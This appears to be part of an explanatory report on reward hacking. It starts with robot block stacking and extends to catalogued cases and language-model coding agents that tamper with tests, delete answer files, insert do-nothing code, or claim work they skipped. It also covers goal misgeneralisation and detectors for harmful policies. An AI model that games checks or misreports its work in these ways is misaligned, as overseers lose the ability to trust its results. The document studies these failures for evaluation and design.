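|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slanted sides make the top object hard to grasp | 72.8% | 87.3% |
| 2 | The robot may first have to turn over the bottom object | 48.8% | 68.3% |
| 3 | A long object has to balance on a slanted one | 61.0% | 75.3% |
| 4 | Two rectangular objects have to line up | 85.1% | 88.3% |
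| 5 | The nearly cylindrical top object can roll off | 71.9% | 88.8% |

Simulation predicted the average result fairly well. DeepMind's *Stacking our way to more general robots* (2021) compares 79 per cent success in simulation with 68 per cent on real robots, but the paper attributes the higher figure to an agent given the objects' exact positions. The camera-based policy succeeded in 71.7 per cent of simulated attempts and 67.9 per cent of real ones, a gap of about 4 percentage points.

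Simulation can still be misleading, as a change to the gripper control showed. In the standard version, the policy could only tell the gripper to open or close. When the researchers allowed intermediate commands, success fell from 74.2 to 66.1 per cent in simulation, but from 67.9 to 20.7 per cent on the real robots. A designer who saw only the simulated results might have considered the two versions similar. Perhaps a light or partial grip could hold an object in simulation but not in reality. The training reward did not cause the difference, and a more complete reward calculated in the same simulator might not have revealed it.

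These figures are also much more precise than those from the building trials. Each real success rate in the gripper comparison comes from 4,000 attempts, so chance could not plausibly explain a 47-point drop. *Beyond Pick-and-Place* contrasts its testing with that of an earlier system for stacking six known stones, whose designers tested it in only 11 attempts.

The large sample was possible because a stack of two objects is quick to make and reset. The success test checks only whether the red object is above the blue one and roughly aligned with it when time runs out, so a stack that would fall a second later or at a light touch still counts as a success.

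### Walls of boulders

*Autonomous Dry Stone* (2023), a doctoral thesis from ETH Zurich, describes an autonomous excavator that built three walls from more than 1,000 boulders and pieces of concrete that weighed one tonne on average. The largest, a permanent retaining wall open to the public, is 65.5 metres long and contains 938 pieces. *A framework for robotic excavation and dry stone construction using on-site materials* reports that the same equipment also shaped the terraces around this wall.

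The excavator followed a planning program and did not learn by maximising a reward. The program proposed positions for each stone using rules adapted from traditional masonry, refined them with a physics simulation, and passed them to a model trained to judge whether a placement was viable. After each stone, a laser scan updated the program's map of the wall to account for settling and imprecise placement. *Grasping and Object Reorientation for Autonomous Construction of Stone Structures* (2021) describes how such an excavator plans its grip from the scanned shape of each stone. The planning therefore accounted for room for the gripper and errors that build up from block to block, both of which caused trouble for Wang and colleagues.

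The walls are evidence that a robot can stack irregular material on a large scale when its designers build these conditions into the process. They do not show that a learned policy would have done worse, because nobody tried one on the same stones. The thesis abstract reports that the experiments revealed shortcomings and necessary improvements, but it mentions no collapse that could be compared with the fallen structures in tasks 9 and 11.

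A 938-piece wall involves many placements but is only one trial of a whole wall. At the fastest rate in the thesis, 12.2 minutes per stone, placing 938 stones would take about 190 hours, so repeating the job to estimate how often such walls fail would be impractical.

### How many attempts a comparison needs

Wang and colleagues conclude that their policy can be reliably deployed to accomplish 80 per cent of the tasks. Their results do not support "reliably", because the robot completed ten of the 14 tasks at the first attempt and they did not test those ten again. A robot that completes a task half the time has an even chance of passing a single trial. If the 14 tasks were a random sample of similar ones, ten successes at the first attempt would be compatible with a true success rate between about 42 and 92 per cent.

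Showing that failures are rare takes many more attempts. A robot that fails 5 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 59 attempts in a row without a failure, so a designer would need roughly 60 consecutive successes to be reasonably confident that the failure rate was below 5 per cent.

None of these projects built the same structures under two different rewards, so their failures show that a condition was missing but not how much adding it to the reward would help. If one reward led to success in 50 per cent of attempts and another in 80 per cent, a conventional trial would need about 40 attempts with each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is more than three times as many as Wang and colleagues made in total.

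Measuring margin directly would require fewer builds. The robot could build on a board that the researchers then tilt slowly until the structure falls. If a 5-centimetre cube has its centre of mass 1 millimetre inside the edge of its support, tilting the board towards that edge tips the cube at about 2 degrees. If the centre of mass is 5 millimetres inside the edge, the cube tips at about 11 degrees, provided friction keeps it from sliding first. Both cubes stand on a level table, so they would count as equal successes in every trial described here.

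## Comparison with reward hacking in other tasks

Rewards have failed in similar ways in computer games, evolved circuits and software. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind keeps a public catalogue of such cases, which began with 30 entries in 2018. She and her colleagues counted around 60 by April 2020. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a later copy of the catalogue, lists 62 entries, and *Goal Misgeneralisation*, another later copy, lists 69, the newest of which is from 2023. The live catalogue may now be longer.

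### What the catalogue includes

Anyone can suggest an entry through an online form. To qualify, a behaviour must clearly be a hack and not just a poor solution. This rule excludes most of the failures with real blocks, because the robots in those trials were genuinely trying to reach their targets.

Only two entries involve stacking. One is the flipped Lego brick. In the other, an agent called R2D3 had to stack two blocks so that one stayed in contact with a sensor on a wall. Human demonstrators stacked the blocks, but the agent pressed a block against the sensor in a precise way, and a bug left the sensor on after contact had ended. A working sensor would have removed the advantage, so this was a model error. But even a working sensor would detect only contact, so an agent might have triggered it by holding a block against it with its gripper.

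In a related entry, a robot arm had to move a box with its gripper deliberately disabled. The arm hit the box in a way that forced the gripper open. The designers had tried to forbid an action, as a filter does, but had blocked only one way of performing it.

Several building failures have close counterparts in other tasks. The robot that kept picking up a cube and putting it back resembles a boat-racing agent that Dharna and colleagues describe. The boat circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It did not finish the race, but it scored 20 per cent more on average than human players. In the game StarCraft II, agents rewarded for damaging enemies waited for some enemies' shields to regenerate, then damaged those enemies again. The robot that held up the top of its tower resembles a simulated four-legged robot in the catalogue that had to carry a ball on its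 back. The four-legged robot dropped the ball into a hole in its leg joint and walked on, which met the condition that the ball must not touch the ground.

A test that ends too soon can reward the wrong behavior even outside a simulator. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers used evolution to configure a real circuit that would produce a steady oscillation. Instead, the circuit worked as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Those signals were stable enough during the 2-millisecond test to earn a high score, but longer observation showed that their frequency fluctuated rapidly. A stacking test that checks only the last moment of an episode has the same weakness.

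### Why the catalogue cannot give frequencies

The catalogue lists only runs in which something odd happened, so it can't be used to calculate how often such behaviour occurs. Contributors choose what to submit, and they are more likely to notice an amusing video than a dull failure. The entries also differ in scope. Three of Sims's creatures have an entry each, while a single entry for hide-and-seek covers four exploits. Some published cases are missing from both copies, including the held tower and the cube that the robot kept replacing.

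The evidence also varies in quality, from research papers to a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back. The shorter of the two copies correctly describes the Lego reward as based on a height threshold, while the longer one describes it as a reward for maximum height.

Dharna and colleagues provide better evidence for individual cases. They selected 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented and told by the researchers involved. However carefully the editors check each one, a selection of surprising stories cannot establish their conclusion that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI.

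### When the reward is right but the agent learns another goal

In goal misgeneralisation, the reward correctly describes what the designer wants, but the agent learns a different goal that earned the same reward during training. The two goals lead to different behaviour only in a new situation. Goal misgeneralisation is easy to confuse with specification gaming, and the longer copy of the catalogue is titled *Goal Misgeneralisation* even though it lists specification gaming. Krakovna's catalogue links to a separate list for misgeneralisation.

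The Connecting task of Bapst and colleagues can illustrate the difference. During training, the three targets were always at the same height. Suppose a designer sets them at three different heights. The agent might build a sturdy, level canopy that touches only one of them, and it would correctly receive one point out of three. It would have learned to build level canopies, which had always reached the targets before, and would still be building them competently. If it instead produced a heap of fallen blocks, the failure would show a lack of skill and give little evidence about its goal.

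The held tower is different because it earned full reward in the situations the robot trained in. No new situation had caused two goals to diverge, so the reward itself was wrong.

Success rates alone don't show whether a policy fails from misgeneralisation or lack of skill. Wang and colleagues' policy, for example, failed more often when they moved the targets and obstacles slightly. If the failed structures reached neatly towards the old target positions, that would suggest the policy had learned the wrong goal. If the structures stopped short or the policy ran out of stable placements, lack of skill would be the more likely cause.

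Krakovna and colleagues define task specification broadly enough to include the training environment, which makes the boundary less clear. By their definition, a designer who always set the targets at one height specified the task badly. The narrower distinction is more useful for choosing a repair. The canopy builder needs training with targets at varied heights, while the robot that held its tower needs a reward that requires it to let go.

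### Do more capable agents exploit rewards more?

Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a very good learning algorithm might exploit a slight mistake that a poorer one would miss. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this idea in an early controlled study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained agents on a proxy reward and evaluated them with a separate reward they treated as the true one.

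Their four environments simulated road traffic, an epidemic, the treatment of diabetes, and Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river. Some of the nine faulty proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, others replaced one measure with another, and one measured the right thing in too small an area. The main comparison varied the number of parameters in the agent's neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

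| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as models grew? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalty for harm to health too small | No | No |
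| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes | No |

The traffic task, which rewarded average speed, shows how behaviour can change abruptly as models get larger. The agent controlled a car that had to merge from a ramp onto a busy road. Smaller models merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped on the ramp. Suppose 20 other cars travel at 25 metres per second if the car stays on the ramp, and all 21 travel at 22 if it merges. Stopping gives an average of about 23.8 across all 21 cars, so it earns more reward than merging, even though the stopped car never finishes its trip. No intermediate behaviour leads gradually from merging to stopping, so an engineer who had tested only the smaller models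 would have had little warning.

Pan and colleagues also varied kinds of capability other than model size. Giving the traffic agent finer control of its acceleration left its proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. Better information about infections had a similar but smaller effect in the epidemic task. In Riverraid, longer training with too little weight on smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although the table lists no fall for larger models. The count of five harmful proxies out of nine therefore applies to model size and could differ for other kinds of capability.

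The count also depends on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the diabetes simulation, larger models reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure for a patient who wants the lowest expected cost, but a patient willing to pay more for lower risk might not.

The proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most cases, including some in which training on the proxy did harm. This matters for construction because a designer might check a reward by confirming that good towers usually score well. That check covers only towers already built, and a better optimiser may find a different kind.

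The building cases also suggest that greater capability should help when the behaviour that scores highest is the intended one, since a more capable agent is better at finding the highest-scoring behaviour. A better learner in the Lego study would have had reason to move on to stacking, whereas one in the study by Li and colleagues might only have held its tower more steadily. One of the Riverraid proxies resembles the Lego case. It rewarded agents for surviving with as few shots as possible, and larger agents also scored more points in the game because they survived longer. However, some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, which earned them a high proxy reward.

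Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller policy that people had judged acceptable. They measured how often a detector rated a random harmful policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Their three detectors scored between 45 and 89 per cent, and each fell below 60 on at least one task. A builder's unfamiliar actions would be similarly hard to interpret, since an unusual placement might be a loophole or a better design. Testing the finished structure directly is more informative when that is possible.

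### Language-model agents

Language-model agents write programs, run them and report the results, and an automatic test often decides whether they have succeeded. An agent that passes the test without doing the work still counts as a success, as Li and colleagues' robot did when it held up its tower.

*Terminal Wrench* (2026) gives the kind of total that the catalogue lacks. Its researchers ran agents on 1,860 tasks and told them to look for ways to pass the tests without doing the work as intended. After more than 40,000 trials, they selected 395 tasks for closer study and confirmed that 331, about 18 per cent of the original tasks, were open to such exploits. This figure covers only loopholes that these agents could find when asked, so it may miss others. It does not measure how often an agent would cheat without the instruction.

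*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) comes closer to measuring that rate. The researchers planted known loopholes in 21 text-game environments so they could tell when a model used one. Each model had five attempts at each environment, 105 in all, and played three games per attempt. They recorded how many attempts involved a hack and how many games the model won without one. Rates varied widely, even between planted bugs of the same general type, and a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another.

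These results qualify the idea that better models exploit more. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 best combined few hacks with many honest wins. A model that can win honestly gains less from a loophole, and its developers may also have trained it not to cheat. Pan and colleagues varied the agent's capability while keeping the proxy fixed, but commercial models differ in both capability and training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of either.

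Training comparisons partly support the original concern. Reinforcement learning for reasoning appears to increase the rate of exploitation substantially, while more reasoning during that training has a weaker effect. Safeguards added when people use the model reduce exploitation but don't eliminate it. Xu and colleagues' experiment shows the reward's role more directly. When they removed two reward terms, their brick-building language model filled its targets with loose bricks. They changed the reward, whereas Pan and colleagues mostly changed the agent, so neither study shows how the two effects combine in a large coding model.

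### What carries over from blocks

A tower test is more reliable after the gripper has let go and moved away, because the robot can no longer influence the result. Similarly, a coding agent's tests are more reliable when run on a clean copy that the agent cannot change. *Terminal Wrench* classifies 322 attempts as tampering with inputs or other shared data that affected the outcome. In an older case from the catalogue, a program-repair system was scored by comparing its output with a file of correct answers. The system deleted the file and produced no output, which the comparison accepted as a match. The arm that moved the table instead of the block also changed something its designers expected to stay fixed.

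Checks in other tasks can also omit a precondition. In 312 attempts in *Terminal Wrench*, agents tried to satisfy a check of the program's text by inserting code that did nothing useful. Such a check doesn't test whether the program uses the code it contains, much as the Lego reward didn't test whether the arm was gripping the raised brick.

A language-model agent's work is often much harder to check than a robot-built structure. A person can see that a tower has fallen, and a simulator can easily repeat the test thousands of times. If an agent claims to have read 500 documents but skipped 25, a reviewer who rereads ten at random has about a 60 per cent chance of picking none of the skipped ones. The reviewer would need to reread about 55 to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, and would then have to recognise that the agent had skipped it. Even rereading the document may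 not reveal this if the agent's summary is plausible.

This contrast is weaker for a structure that is barely stable. It looks successful until someone pushes it or tilts the table, just as a program may pass every test and fail on the first unusual input. But the engineer knows which forces to test the structure with, while there may be no comparable list of disturbances for a legal summary or a piece of research.

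A language model also receives the task in words, so the designer can influence its behaviour through instructions, such as by forbidding changes to the tests or, as in *Terminal Wrench*, encouraging a search for loopholes. A block-stacking policy trained only on a numerical reward receives no instructions. However, a language-model agent may work on thousands of different tasks, and good behaviour on the tests for some tasks is limited evidence of how it will behave on the others. A fault in a stacking policy is usually confined to the kind of structure the policy learned to build.

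### Are these failures ordinary debugging?

Reward hacking can reasonably be seen as an ordinary part of engineering. Designers tried a reward, watched the result and corrected the mistake, often with a simple change. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent playing Pokemon Red that earned reward for seeing new images and stayed in the starting town to watch animated flowers and water. Its designer raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent began to explore. Krakovna and colleagues note that, for someone testing a learning algorithm, exploiting a loophole is a good sign because the algorithm has found a new way to achieve its stated objective.

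Describing this work as "debugging" also helps readers avoid reading too much into the behaviour. The robot was rewarded for raising a reference point on the brick, and it learned to do so by flipping the brick. This does not show that it understood what its designers wanted and chose to deceive them. We also cannot infer from a collection of such mistakes how likely a much more general system is to cheat.

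These examples are instructive because they can be worked out in full. A reader can calculate how much reward the robot received for holding a brick, see why stacking seemed not worth the risk, and check whether a new reward would change that. Few cases involving large language models are so easy to analyse. Dharna and colleagues conclude more broadly that designers should continue to distrust a new objective even after extensive testing. This is sensible if the tests repeat the assumptions built into the reward. A single test with the gripper withdrawn could have revealed that the gripper was holding the tower up, which more episodes scored by block position would never have shown.

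Both descriptions are fair, but calling the work debugging assumes that the team will notice the bug. Builders could use the method of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* to measure how often teams do. They could plant a known fault in a stacking simulator, such as a contact sensor that sometimes sticks, train 20 agents from different random starting points, and have someone who did not know about the fault inspect the results. The share of agents that exploited the fault would be the exploitation rate for that task, and the share of those agents that passed inspection would show how far to trust the debugging.
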